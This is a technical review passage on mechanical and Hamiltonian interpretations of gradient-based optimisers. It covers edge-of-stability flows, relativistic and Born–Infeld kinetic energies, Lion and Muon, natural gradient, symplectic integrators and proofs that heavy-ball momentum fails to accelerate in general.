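Other models let the amplitude of the bounces change over time. In the central flow, σ² jumps to its final value as soon as the sharpness reaches 2/η. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the amplitude its own differential equation, so it lags behind the sharpness. On a convolutional network, this reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η when gradient descent first reaches the edge, then oscillates around it in smaller and smaller swings. In parameter space, the two flows were still closer to each other than either was to gradient descent.

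*Rod Flow* (2026) treats two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod and tracks their midpoint and half their difference. Its test case is the loss √(1 + a²b²), whose minima lie on the two axes and have curvature a² or b². Gradient flow stops at the nearest minimum, however sharp it is. Gradient descent bounces across the valley until the curvature has fallen to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and the rod's motion closely matches this behaviour.

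Three months later, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extended the rod to the heavy-ball method, Nesterov's method and Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients. With momentum, the state consists of position and momentum, and both flip around their centres at every step, so the rod lies in the combined space of positions and momenta. In November, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) used this description to derive central flows for the heavy-ball method and Adam, which the 2024 paper lacked.

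### What remains of the particle

The central flow acts like a massless particle that moves through a thick fluid, with the loss as its potential energy. When the particle reaches the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, it slides along that boundary as if along a wall, which exerts just enough force to stop it from crossing. Cohen and colleagues make this comparison, noting that the type of equation that determines σ² is common in contact mechanics. The force also follows from the potential energy of the oscillations. An oscillation with mean square displacement σ² in a valley of curvature s has an average potential energy of ½σ²s, and the extra term in the flow is the negative gradient of that energy.

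The kinetic energy has not disappeared, but it now belongs to the bounce. Let the iterates alternate between x̄ + δ and x̄ − δ. The friction term in the finite-difference equation is then zero, and what remains is

∇f(x̄ + δ) = 2(1+β)δ/η and ∇f(x̄ − δ) = −2(1+β)δ/η.

These are exactly the conditions for the function

½f(x̄ + δ) + ½f(x̄ − δ) − (1+β)|δ|²/η

to be stationary in x̄ and δ. Its first two terms are the average potential energy. On the clock t = kη the particle covers a distance 2|δ| in a time η, and with Tanaka and Kunin's mass η(1+β)/2 its kinetic energy is (1+β)|δ|²/η, the last term. So a two-step bounce makes the average of kinetic minus potential energy stationary, and this holds for plain gradient descent as well, although its other paths have no such action.

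*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* builds its theory on a function of this type, the edge coupling, whose stationary points are the two-step bounces. Its version for the heavy-ball method treats position and momentum as separate variables, but in a bounce the position fixes the momentum, because a bounce of half-width δ needs steps of length 2|δ|. An ordinary particle, by contrast, can start from any position with any velocity.

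On the loss ½λx², the function above reduces to (½λ − (1+β)/η)δ². It is stationary for every δ when λ = 2(1+β)/η, which is the stability threshold. The mass comes from a small-η expansion that fails well below this curvature, but it still gives the threshold exactly.

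## What changes when the kinetic energy is changed?

Changing the kinetic energy changes how an optimiser turns accumulated gradients into a step. The heavy-ball method takes a step proportional to its momentum. Other kinetic energies cap the step, enlarge it when the momentum is small, or keep only the sign of the momentum. The loss still supplies the force, and friction still removes energy. Several of these changes help a lot on small test functions, but the measured gains on neural networks are mostly small.

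### One scheme for many optimisers

Let p be the particle's momentum and K(p) its kinetic energy as a function of momentum. *Hamiltonian Descent Methods* uses the equations

x′ = ∇K(p) and p′ = −∇f(x) − γp,

where γ is a damping rate, equal to μ/m for an ordinary particle. K is convex and has its lowest value, zero, at p = 0. The total energy K(p) + f(x) changes at the rate

∇K(p) · (−∇f(x) − γp) + ∇f(x) · ∇K(p) = −γp · ∇K(p),

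which is never positive, because K is convex with its minimum at zero. The energy law thus holds for every such K.

A Lagrangian needs the kinetic energy as a function of velocity. The Legendre transform supplies it: T(v) is the largest value that p · v − K(p) takes over all p. For K = |p|²/(2m) the maximum lies at p = mv, and T is the familiar ½m|v|². If T is smooth, the Lagrangian

ℒ(x, x′, t) = exp(γt)[T(x′) − f(x)]

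gives back the two equations, by the same calculation as for the ordinary particle with friction.

For steps of length h, the corresponding optimiser is

p(k+1) = βp(k) − h∇f(x(k)) and x(k+1) = x(k) + h∇K(p(k+1)), with β = exp(−γh).

*Conformal Symplectic and Relativistic Optimization* (França, Sulam and colleagues, 2019) shows that with the quadratic K, the update rule is exactly the heavy-ball method, with η = h²/m. For other smooth kinetic energies, the rule also follows from a discrete action, the sum of β^(−k)[T((x(k+1) − x(k))/h) − f(x(k))]. The derivation is the same as for the heavy ball, with p in place of m times the velocity.

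### Matching the kinetic energy to the loss

The ordinary particle is slow on the loss f(x) = x⁴/4 because the force on it, −x³, almost vanishes near the minimum. Friction soon dominates, so x′ is about −x³/γ and the distance to the minimum shrinks only as √(γ/(2t)). With γ = 4, going from x = 1 to x = 0.01 takes about 20,000 units of time.

Changing the kinetic energy to K(p) = ¾|p|^(4/3) makes the velocity the cube root of the momentum. This enlarges small momenta, so a momentum of 0.000001 gives a velocity of 0.01. With γ = 4, one exact solution is x = exp(−t) with p = −x³. The velocity is −x, as the first equation requires, and p′ = 3x³ equals −x³ + 4x³, as the second requires. The particle moves from x = 1 to x = 0.01 in 4.6 units of time.

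This K is the Legendre transform of the loss x⁴/4, so T(v) is v⁴/4, the same function with velocity in place of distance. *Hamiltonian Descent Methods* proves that for any convex loss, a K built from the loss's Legendre transform in this way gives exponential convergence at a rate that doesn't depend on the loss. This requires first shifting the loss so that its minimum is at the origin with value zero. For a quadratic loss ½x · Ax, the matched K is ½p · A⁻¹p. The equation of motion becomes x″ + γx′ + x = 0, which doesn't contain the curvatures, so steep and shallow directions converge at the same rate.

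If f is |x|^b/b and K is |p|^a/a, convergence in continuous time is exponential exactly when 1/a + 1/b is at least 1, so some mismatch between f and K is tolerable. The conditions for the explicit algorithms with fixed steps hold only when the sum equals 1. The heavy ball has a = 2, so among power functions it meets these conditions only for the quadratic.

Finding the Legendre transform of a loss is usually harder than minimising it, so the paper allows K to be any function that stays above a fixed fraction of the exact transform in the region the particle visits. Choosing K then requires knowing only how fast the loss grows near its minimum and far away. For neural network losses, which aren't convex, the theory guarantees only that one of the explicit methods reaches points with zero gradient, under certain conditions. The paper's opening demonstration uses a quartic in two parameters.

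### A speed limit

A steep loss causes the opposite problem, steps that are too long. França and colleagues use the kinetic energy of special relativity, in which nothing moves faster than a speed c:

K(p) = c√(|p|² + m²c²), with velocity ∇K(p) = cp/√(|p|² + m²c²).

When |p| is much less than mc, the velocity is close to p/m and the particle behaves like the heavy ball. As |p| grows, the speed approaches c from below, so no step is longer than hc. The Legendre transform, apart from a constant, is T(v) = mc²(1 − √(1 − |v|²/c²)), which is close to ½m|v|² at low speed.

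In the earlier example f(x) = x⁴/4, suppose both methods start at rest at x = 20, with h = 0.1, m = 1 and β = 0.9. Heavy ball first moves by −80, to x = −60. Its next step is +2,088, and the run diverges. With c = 10, the relativistic particle moves just under 1 unit per step and reaches the minimum after 20 steps. The speed limit prevents divergence here, but the particle still overshoots the minimum at nearly full speed, because the limit applies to the step and not to the momentum, which has grown to more than 900.

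França and colleagues tested a version of the relativistic method that moves the parameters twice per gradient, each time by less than hc/2. (They print this bound as 1/δ, where δ = 4/(c²h²), but it should be 1/√δ by their own formula.) They compared it with the heavy ball and Nesterov's method on quadratic losses with 50 and 500 parameters, the curved valley of the Rosenbrock function in 100 dimensions, and filling in a 100 × 100 matrix from 30 per cent of its entries. They tuned each method on each problem by automatic search. The relativistic method converged faster than the other two on these problems, but all three performed similarly on several other functions with quadratic growth.

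The gains were largest on functions that grow faster than a quadratic. On the two-parameter Beale function, whose minimum lies in a flat, narrow valley, only the relativistic method found the minimum. The method includes Nesterov's method and a close relative of the heavy ball as special cases, so with good tuning it should rarely lose. The search's choice of a finite speed limit on the steep problems is more informative, because it could have switched the limit off. None of the tests trained a neural network.

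### A speed limit set by the loss

De Luca and Silverstein let the speed limit depend on position. Write V(x) for the loss minus an estimate of its lowest value. Their Lagrangian, which physicists know from the theory of Born and Infeld, is

ℒ = −V(x)√(1 − |x′|²/V(x)).

This is a relativistic particle with mass 1 and c² = V. At low speed it reduces to ½|x′|² − V, the ordinary Lagrangian. In general, the loss and the kinetic energy no longer separate into two terms, because the loss sets both the potential and the speed limit. Without friction, the energy E = V/√(1 − |x′|²/V) is constant. Solving for the speed gives

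|x′| = √V · √(1 − V²/E²).

A particle that starts at rest initially has V = E. Once V has fallen to a tenth of E, the particle moves at 99.5 per cent of its speed limit √V. After that, it slows down only because the limit shrinks.

In a shallow valley ½λx², the Born–Infeld particle's distance to the minimum shrinks as exp(−t√(λ/2)), while that of an ordinary particle dominated by friction shrinks as exp(−λt/μ). Reducing λ a hundredfold therefore slows the Born–Infeld particle by a factor of 10 and the ordinary particle by a factor of 100. This advantage assumes fixed friction μ. If μ falls with the curvature, as in μ = 2√λ, the ordinary particle also slows by only a factor of 10.

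Because its energy is constant, the particle cannot stop in a poor local minimum, since its speed is zero only where V is 0 or E. It may still circle in one region forever, so De Luca and Silverstein add random bounces that change the direction of the momentum but not its magnitude. They also rescale the momentum after each step to correct the energy error caused by the finite step size, and neither the bounces nor the rescaling comes from the Lagrangian.

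On the Ackley function, a two-parameter surface with many small pits around one deep minimum, the bouncing optimiser got within 0.0005 of the lowest value from 90 of 100 random starting points, compared with 2 for gradient descent with momentum. The bouncing optimiser ran five times from each point, and De Luca and Silverstein set its starting energy high enough to escape the first pit. Gradient descent with momentum stayed in the nearest pit when its steps were small and jumped about without settling when they were large.

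No such gap appeared in the neural network results. On MNIST, a small convolutional network reached a mean test accuracy of 99.18 per cent with the bouncing optimiser and 99.17 per cent with momentum. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 92.4 and 92.6 per cent respectively. De Luca and Silverstein present these runs as a first check that the method works with mini-batches, not as a thorough comparison, but the runs show that a network can train without friction.

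### Lion and Muon: particles without mass

As the mass in the relativistic kinetic energy tends to zero, K approaches c|p| and the velocity approaches cp/|p|. In this limit the particle always moves at its maximum speed, c, as light does, and the momentum determines only its direction.

If every parameter has its own speed limit of 1, K is the sum of the absolute values of the momenta, and each parameter's velocity is the sign of its momentum. Parameters with momenta 3 and −0.001 therefore take steps of equal length in opposite directions. This is the core of Lion, an optimiser found by an automated search over update rules.

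Muon, a newer optimiser, applies the same idea to a network's weight matrices. A momentum matrix P can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ contains the singular values, the factors by which P stretches vectors in different directions. Muon replaces every nonzero singular value with 1 and steps along UVᵀ. The matching K is the sum of the singular values, or nuclear norm. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, use this to place Muon in a family of optimisers that generalises Lion by allowing any convex K. In this family the velocity comes from a mixture of the stored momentum and the newest gradient, a refinement that the basic scheme leaves out.

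For such a particle with one parameter, the kinetic energy as a function of velocity, T(v), is the largest value of pv − |p| over all p. If |v| is at most 1, this expression is never positive and equals zero at p = 0, so T(v) = 0. If |v| is greater than 1, a large enough p with the same sign as v makes the expression as large as one likes, so T(v) is infinite. For several parameters, T is zero if every speed is at most 1 and infinite otherwise. Chen and colleagues recall that T is likewise either zero or infinite whenever K is a norm. For Muon, T is zero if the largest singular value of the velocity matrix is at most 1 and infinite otherwise.

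Mass is the extra momentum a particle needs for a little extra speed. This particle needs none below the speed limit, and at the limit no amount of momentum makes it faster. The velocity therefore doesn't determine the momentum, since a parameter moving at velocity 1 may have any positive momentum. The Euler–Lagrange equation, which needs a derivative of T, no longer gives an ordinary equation of motion with mass times acceleration. The kinetic energy now only constrains the velocity.

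The constraint also holds in discrete steps. *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (2026) states the exact Muon step as minimising the loss predicted from the momentum, over all weight matrices within a distance η of the current one. Within that distance, Muon has no penalty for moving further, unlike gradient descent, whose penalty grows with the distance. Muon measures distance by the largest singular value of the change, so one step alters a layer's output for an input a by at most η|a|. In practice, Muon uses an approximation to UVᵀ, so the singular values of a real step are only roughly equal.

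The absence of mass changes how the optimiser responds to curvature. On the loss ½λx², the momentum of the sign method follows p(k+1) = βp(k) − hλx(k). Dividing by λ shows that p/λ follows the same recursion for every λ. Since p and p/λ have the same sign, the method takes the same steps whether the curvature is 0.01 or 10,000. Unlike the heavy ball, it therefore has no curvature threshold above which it diverges.

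However, the sign method converges only if the learning rate shrinks. With η fixed at 0.1 and β = 0.9, starting at rest from x = 1, it overshoots to −0.6, returns to 0.4, and ends up swinging between 0.3 and −0.3 indefinitely. Its behaviour is also exactly independent of curvature only when the steep and shallow directions of the loss line up with individual parameters, which they do not in a neural network.

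Mustafi, Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Move on Muon*, restore a small mass ε > 0 by replacing each singular value s in Muon's kinetic energy K with √(s² + ε²) − ε. This is the relativistic kinetic energy with c = 1 and mass ε, applied to each singular value separately. A singular value well below ε gives a velocity roughly proportional to it, and one well above ε gives a velocity just under 1. As ε tends to zero, the method becomes Muon.

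With this smoothing, Mustafi and colleagues derive the ordinary differential equation that Muon approaches as the step size shrinks, and prove that the total energy never increases along its solutions. The loss can still rise for a while, as it does for the heavy ball. To prove that the loss itself shrinks exponentially, they need further assumptions, including a bound on the momentum and a condition that rules out poor stationary points. They also extend the equation to large populations of particles, a common idealisation of very wide networks.

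Chen and colleagues found that adding weight decay makes the zero-or-infinite function reappear in the potential energy. With weight decay, the optimiser subtracts ηω times the parameters at every step, with ω > 0. For the sign method, the push on a parameter is at most 1 and the pull towards zero is ω|x|, so the pull is larger whenever |x| exceeds 1/ω, whatever the gradients are. The optimiser behaves as if the loss had an extra term T(ωx)/ω, which is zero for |x| up to 1/ω and infinite beyond. For Muon, the limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, so with ω = 0.1 that value cannot stay above 10.

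The kinetic energy also determines the effect of weight decay. In heavy-ball training, weight decay adds a term proportional to |x|² to the loss, whereas in Muon it limits the spectral norm of the weight matrices. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the learning rate shrinks suitably, Muon with weight decay converges to points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum within this limit, though such a point need not be the lowest one.

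### A metric that varies from place to place

The kinetic energies so far, apart from Born and Infeld's, depend only on momentum. Let the cost of moving also depend on position, through a positive definite matrix G(x), called a metric:

T = ½m x′ · G(x)x′ and K = p · G(x)⁻¹p/(2m).

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, start from this kinetic energy and derive the natural gradient, a method that predates the mechanical reading. The momentum is p = mG(x)x′, so the friction force −γp is −γmG(x)x′. Because G varies, the equation of motion also contains a force that is quadratic in the velocity. Now let the mass tend to zero while μ = γm stays fixed. All the terms with m alone vanish, and what remains is μG(x)x′ = −∇f(x), or

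x′ = −G(x)⁻¹∇f(x)/μ.

This limit is natural gradient flow. The metric remains even though the kinetic energy has vanished, because the friction depends on it. With an ordinary friction force −μx′, the same limit would be plain gradient flow.

For a model that outputs probabilities, the standard choice of G is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how easily one can distinguish the model's predictions before and after a small parameter change, so the flow doesn't depend on the units of the parameters. If we replace a parameter u with v = 10u, the gradient with respect to v is ten times smaller, and converting the step back to u divides it by ten again. Gradient descent in v therefore moves u 100 times more slowly at the same learning rate. The Fisher matrix changes by the factor that cancels this slowdown.

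Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the natural gradient with a Gaussian whose mean has to be learned. At each step, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in a direction with variance s by 1 − η/s. If the variances are 1 and 0.01, stability requires η below 0.02, so the error in the broad direction falls by less than 2 per cent per step. The natural gradient multiplies both errors by 1 − η, so it reaches the correct mean in one step when η = 1.

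The full matrix G is as large as the Hessian, and the method needs its inverse, so large networks require approximations. Vafaii and colleagues avoid approximating in a special case where the natural gradient has a closed form, a sparse autoencoder that describes each internal state of a language model by a small number of features. After training on about 6 million words or word fragments, their model matched existing autoencoders trained on 8 billion in a test of how well single features detect concepts. Their model also infers the features differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

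### The metric of the loss surface

A ball that rolls on the surface with height f(x) moves sideways with velocity x′ and up or down with velocity ∇f(x) · x′. With mass 1 its kinetic energy is

T = ½|x′|² + ½(∇f(x) · x′)²,

which corresponds to the metric G = I + ∇f∇fᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call it the induced metric. Inverting G is easy in this case, because G⁻¹∇f is just ∇f/(1 + |∇f|²). This is the same divisor that separates a real ball from the usual mechanical model of an optimiser.

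Harvey (2025), in *The Optimiser Hidden in Plain Sight*, uses the divisor to build optimisers with the step

−η∇f(x)/(1 + ξ|∇f(x)|²),

where ξ sets the vertical scale of the surface. On gentle slopes this is gradient descent. The step is longest when the gradient has length 1/√ξ, and it becomes shorter on steeper slopes, whereas a relativistic step approaches its maximum and stays there. With ξ = 0.01, a gradient of 10 gives a step of 5η, and a gradient of 1,000 gives only 0.1η.

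A second version uses the logarithm of the loss as the height. A third combines the divisor with RMSprop, which scales each parameter's step much as Adam does. Harvey starts from gradient flow and adds momentum afterwards, so these methods use the rolling ball's metric but not its equation of motion.

On five standard test functions with many local minima or narrow valleys, the logarithmic version was the only optimiser to find the lowest point every time. Harvey then trained four small networks, automatically searching 500 settings for each optimiser (200 on CIFAR-10). The table gives the averages over the 50 best runs. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next character. AdamW is Adam with a separate weight decay.

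| Optimiser | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Regression loss | Perplexity on Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 97.8% | 60.1% | 0.056 | 8.64 |
| Induced metric | 97.9% | 56.2% | 0.043 | 9.36 |
| Induced metric, logarithm of loss | 98.0% | 59.8% | 0.057 | 8.80 |
| AdamW | 97.8% | 81.7% | 0.038 | 4.44 |
| Induced metric with RMSprop | 97.9% | 82.6% | 0.036 | 4.43 |
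| Muon | 98.0% | 83.0% | 0.044 | 4.45 |

The large differences are between the methods that rescale gradients by parameter or by singular value and those that don't. Adding the induced metric to RMSprop changes little. On every task, the combined method's lead over AdamW is smaller than the spread among the 50 runs. Used alone, the induced metric improves results on the regression task and worsens them on CIFAR-10. The logarithmic version is the best on test functions but no better than momentum on three of the four networks.

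Even the large differences need careful interpretation. Harvey's momentum runs reached 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, while De Luca and Silverstein's reached 92.6 per cent with the same architecture. Harvey used large batches of 1,024 images, without a learning-rate schedule or altered copies of the training images, so the weak result may come from the training recipe as much as from the kinetic energy.

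In May 2026, Jacobsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Yet*, used the induced metric with the mass kept in. The potential energy is κ times the height above the lowest loss, where κ > 0 plays the role of gravity, and the equation of motion is

x″ = −(κ + x′ · ∇²f(x)x′) ∇f(x)/(1 + |∇f(x)|²) − a√T x′.

The term with the Hessian ∇²f arises because the particle must follow a curved surface. The last term is friction, with a strength a > 0 that the user chooses and a coefficient that grows with the particle's speed.

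The method is for sampling minima rather than training a network. Large networks have connected regions of parameters that fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. The method starts at a trained network, gives the particle a random push, and lets friction bring it to rest at another minimum. The spread of predictions across many such runs indicates how much uncertainty to attach to the network's predictions.

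Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the kinetic energy falls below any chosen level ε within a time E₀/(2aε^(3/2)), where E₀ is the initial energy. For E₀ = 1, a = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 5,000 units of time. Under standard assumptions, the particle almost surely ends at a local minimum, which may not be the lowest one.

They compared the sampler with three versions of the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian distribution around the trained parameters. On six small classification datasets, with networks of three layers of 16 units, the sampler's predicted probabilities were the most accurate on four. A convolutional network with about 44,000 parameters gave these results:

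| Training data and measure | Best Laplace method | Sampler |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| MNIST negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.609 | 0.271 |
| Fashion-MNIST accuracy | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST negative log-likelihood | 9.21 | 1.44 |

The sampler gains most on the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes. It also recognised unfamiliar images better. When a network trained on MNIST digits was shown a familiar image and one from the EMNIST dataset of handwritten characters, it was more uncertain about the EMNIST image 96 per cent of the time with the sampler and 85 per cent with the best Laplace method. The main comparisons don't include the simple alternative of training several networks from different starting points. Each sample requires solving the equation of motion in the full parameter space, and Jacobsen and colleagues name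 the computation this takes as the method's main limitation.

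## Does keeping the mechanical structure make a better optimiser?

The loss, the kinetic energy and the friction determine a continuous motion. Many step-by-step rules approximate that motion, and some of them diverge where the motion converges. *On dissipative symplectic integration with applications to gradient-based optimization* (França, Jordan and Vidal, 2020) proposes choosing a rule that preserves the geometry of the motion. Such a rule should inherit the motion's stability and convergence rate, which would remove the need to prove convergence for each algorithm separately. The evidence is stronger for stability than for convergence rate. On strongly convex losses, Nesterov's method accelerates even though it distorts the geometry, while the heavy-ball method preserves the geometry exactly but does not accelerate in general.

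### Why the obvious steps diverge

Nesterov's differential equation is equivalent to the pair x′ = (2/t)(z − x) and z′ = −(t/2)∇f(x), where z is the look-ahead point. The simplest way to turn the pair into steps is the explicit Euler method, which multiplies each rate of change by the tick h. With t = kh and η = h², this gives

x(k+1) = x(k) + (2/k)(z(k) − x(k)),

z(k+1) = z(k) − ½ηk∇f(x(k)).

On the loss ½λx², step k multiplies the area of a small patch of states (x, z) by 1 − 2/k + ηλ. The patch eventually expands because the friction term −2/k fades as k grows, while ηλ, an error of the method, stays constant. For ηλ = 0.1 the expansion starts after step 20, and in the long run the swings of x grow by almost 5 per cent per step. A smaller learning rate only delays the divergence.

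Wibisono and colleagues fixed this by adding a third point. For Nesterov's equation, they first take a gradient step from x(k) to a point y(k), then update z with the gradient at y(k), and finally set x(k+1) to a weighted average of y(k) and z(k), with weights k/(k+2) and 2/(k+2). If the gradient step has learning rate η, the area factor becomes (1 − ηλ)k/(k+2), which is below 1 whenever ηλ is between 0 and 1. For the faster members of the family, a step on a Taylor approximation replaces the gradient step. The extra point does not come from the Lagrangian, and *Optimization algorithms inspired by the geometry of dissipative systems* (Bravetti, Daza-Torres and colleagues, 2019) calls the construction heuristic.

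On a quadratic loss, it is enough to make a smaller change, updating x first and then using the gradient at the new x to update z. The area factor is then exactly 1 − 2/k, which comes from friction alone, and the swings shrink as long as ηλ is below 4.

### Symplectic steps

The order of the updates matters for a general reason, which is easiest to see without friction. For one parameter, frictionless motion preserves area in the plane of position x and momentum p. For several parameters, it preserves the sum of the signed areas that a patch of states covers in each parameter's plane. A step that preserves this sum is called symplectic.

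Take a particle of mass 1 on the loss ½λx². The explicit Euler method multiplies its energy ½p² + ½λx² by 1 + h²λ at every step. If the particle instead updates p first and then moves with the new p, the step is symplectic, and it conserves

½p² + ½λx² − ½hλxp

exactly. This is the energy of a slightly different system, often called the shadow system. Barp, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents*, explain that most numerical methods follow some shadow system, with an error that is exponentially small when the tick is short. For a symplectic method, the shadow system is itself mechanical and has a conserved energy close to the original one, which keeps errors from building up over long runs.

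In *On Symplectic Optimization*, Betancourt, Jordan and Wilson used a Legendre transform to rewrite the Bregman Lagrangian in terms of position and momentum, then applied the leapfrog method, a standard symplectic scheme. According to Bravetti and colleagues, the paper's experiments reproduced the polynomial convergence rates of the continuous motion, and adding a gradient flow produced exponential convergence late in the run.

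### One step of heavy ball and one step of Nesterov

With a constant damping rate γ, friction shrinks the area of every patch in the plane of x and p by a factor of exp(−γt) over time t. A method that reproduces this shrinkage exactly is called conformal symplectic, and França and colleagues showed in their paper on relativistic optimisation that the heavy ball method is one.

The proof splits the heavy-ball step into three moves:

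1. Multiply the momentum p by β = exp(−γh).
2. Subtract h∇f(x) from p.
3. Add (h/m)p to x.

Move 1 multiplies the area by β. Move 2 shifts each p by an amount that depends only on x, so it slants the patch without changing its area. Move 3 does the same with x and p swapped. The total factor is therefore β for each parameter, for any loss and any learning rate, including in runs that diverge.

Nesterov's method needs two moves. The first extrapolates to u = x + (h/m)βp and multiplies the momentum by β, which gives the factor β. The second uses the gradient at u to update both variables:

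x(k+1) = u − η∇f(u) and p(k+1) = βp(k) − h∇f(u).

The new position depends only on u, and a gradient step multiplies small distances along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The total factor is therefore β(1 − ηλ), where λ is the curvature at the extrapolated point.

For β = 0.9 and ηλ = 0.5, the heavy ball keeps 90 per cent of the area per step and Nesterov's method keeps 45 per cent. On a quadratic loss where both methods oscillate, each step multiplies the size of the swings by the square root of the area factor, which is 0.95 for the heavy ball and 0.67 for Nesterov's method. In directions of negative curvature, Nesterov's method has the larger area factor. With ηλ = −0.2, its factor is 1.08, and the distance of its iterates from a saddle point grows by a factor of 1.61 per step, against 1.5 for the heavy ball.

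Shrinking area does not guarantee convergence, because a patch can become thinner and longer at the same time. At ηλ = 4, the heavy ball with β = 0.9 multiplies areas by 0.9 each step, but it multiplies lengths by 0.6 in one direction and 1.5 in another, so the run diverges.

According to França and colleagues, Nesterov's extra damping can speed up convergence but narrows the range of stable learning rates. A leapfrog method with friction, which is conformal symplectic like the heavy ball, remains stable up to h²λ/m = 4 for any β, beyond the heavy ball's limit of 2(1 + β).

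Experiments with a relativistic optimiser used an automatic search to tune a parameter α, which makes the method conformal symplectic at α = 1 and gives it Nesterov's extra damping at α = 0. On two quadratic losses and the Rosenbrock function, which has a curved valley, the search tended to select values near 1. This is direct evidence that keeping the mechanical structure helps, but only on small test problems with exact gradients.

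### Friction that changes with time

Nesterov's friction, 3/t, varies with time, so its motion does not shrink areas at a constant rate. A change of variable removes the shrinkage. For constant friction, this means replacing p with P = exp(γt)p, the momentum that comes from the time-dependent Lagrangian. The factor exp(γt) exactly cancels the shrinkage, so areas in the plane of x and P stay constant. The same approach works for any time-dependent friction. França, Jordan and Vidal treat time as an extra coordinate with its own momentum, which embeds the motion with friction in a larger system without friction. Methods that preserve the geometry of this larger system are called presymplectic.

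Their main theorem covers motions with the energy function

H = exp(−a(t))T + exp(b(t))f(x),

where T is the kinetic energy and a and b are increasing functions that produce the friction. Let a presymplectic method have order of accuracy r. The theorem states that, for an exponentially long time, the method's gap to the lowest loss equals the gap of the continuous motion plus an error of order h^r exp(−b(t)). The error itself shrinks, so the method keeps the continuous rate.

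If one step can multiply the distance between two states by at most 1 + hG, the theorem requires exp(Gt − a(t)) to remain bounded, so a(t) must grow at least as fast as Gt. França, Jordan and Vidal call their assumptions mild, but accelerated methods do not satisfy this one in general. For Nesterov's equation, a(t) is 3 log t, which grows too slowly for any positive G. For constant friction and mass 1, the friction must be at least G, which is larger than √L because the force changes that quickly along the steepest direction. The accelerated method for strongly convex losses uses the much smaller friction 2√σ, where σ is the strong convexity constant. The theorem therefore guarantees rates for heavily damped motions but not for most of the lightly damped ones that make acceleration possible.

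Members of the Bregman family with p above 2 need steps that shrink over time. But a symplectic method's errors no longer stay bounded when the step length varies, because each step length has its own shadow energy. *Practical Perspectives on Symplectic Accelerated Optimization* (Duruisseaux and Leok, 2022) avoids this by using an artificial clock τ with dt/dτ = g(t) and replacing H with g(t)(H + p_t), where p_t is the momentum conjugate to t. Equal steps of τ then produce unequal steps of t, and the method remains symplectic in the larger space that includes t and p_t. The same technique can simulate one member of the Bregman family on the clock of another.

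In their own tests, resetting the momentum during the run, which suppresses oscillations, made the algorithms much faster and easier to tune, and made the varying clock unnecessary.

### The heavy ball does not accelerate in general

If preserving the geometry were enough for speed, the heavy ball would be fast on all strongly convex losses. It is fast on quadratic ones. In *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method*, Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut (2023) recall the best known rates for the distance to the minimiser. If the largest curvature L is 10,000 times the smallest curvature σ, a well-tuned heavy ball reduces the distance by a factor of e every 50 steps, while the guaranteed rates for Nesterov's method and gradient descent give the same reduction every 200 and 5,000 steps.

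The tuning that achieves this can fail on other losses. Lessard and colleagues' one-parameter example has slope 25x for x below 1, x + 24 between 1 and 2, and 25x − 24 above 2, so its curvature is always 1 or 25. For quadratic losses with curvatures in this range, the best setting is η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, which shrinks the distance to the minimum by about a third per step. On the example, however, the same setting can cycle forever through −1.80, 2.12 and 0.65, never reaching the minimum at zero. Every step still multiplies areas by 4/9, but nearby states close in on the cycle instead of the minimum. The continuous particle cannot cycle like this, because friction removes energy whenever it moves.

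A different tuning might avoid the cycle and still be fast. Goujaud and colleagues prove that none does. For every choice of η and β, at least one of two things happens:

- On quadratic losses, the heavy ball's distance to the minimiser shrinks no faster than by the factor (1 − Cσ/L)/(1 + Cσ/L) per step, where C is any constant above 50/3.
- On some two-parameter loss with curvature between σ and L, the heavy ball cycles forever around the corners of a regular polygon.

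The proof runs the update rule backwards. If the iterates visit the corners in order, the rule dictates the gradient at each corner:

∇f(x(k)) = [(1 + β)x(k) − x(k+1) − βx(k−1)]/η.

A strongly convex loss with these gradients exists if and only if a finite set of inequalities holds. Because the polygon is symmetric, these inequalities reduce to a single quadratic inequality in η for each number of corners. Goujaud and colleagues show that every tuning fast enough to avoid the first case satisfies this inequality for some polygon.

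A tuning that converges on all these losses can therefore beat gradient descent by a constant factor of at most about 17. With L = 10,000σ, heavy ball with such a tuning needs at least 300 steps to reduce the distance to the minimum by a factor of e, which is not far from the 200 that Nesterov's method needs. With L = 1,000,000σ, it needs at least 30,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for Nesterov's method. The cycles persist under small errors in the starting point, the tuning and the gradients, and requiring the loss to be smoother does not restore acceleration.

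The two-parameter theorem left open whether one-parameter losses were easier. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues, October 2026) proves that they are not. The proof rotates the polygon by a suitable angle and projects its corners onto a line. The projected points still form a heavy-ball cycle for some one-parameter loss with the same curvature bounds, so the theorem also holds for one parameter. The construction has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

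### Does geometry explain acceleration?

Conformal symplectic steps are neither sufficient for acceleration, as the heavy ball shows, nor necessary, as Nesterov's method shows. In 2018, Zhang, Mokhtari, Sra and Jadbabaie also obtained acceleration from standard Runge–Kutta methods, general-purpose schemes that do not preserve the symplectic geometry. Their result requires a convex loss with several bounded derivatives, and a scheme of order s has the rate 1/k^(2s/(s+1)), which approaches 1/k² only as s grows.

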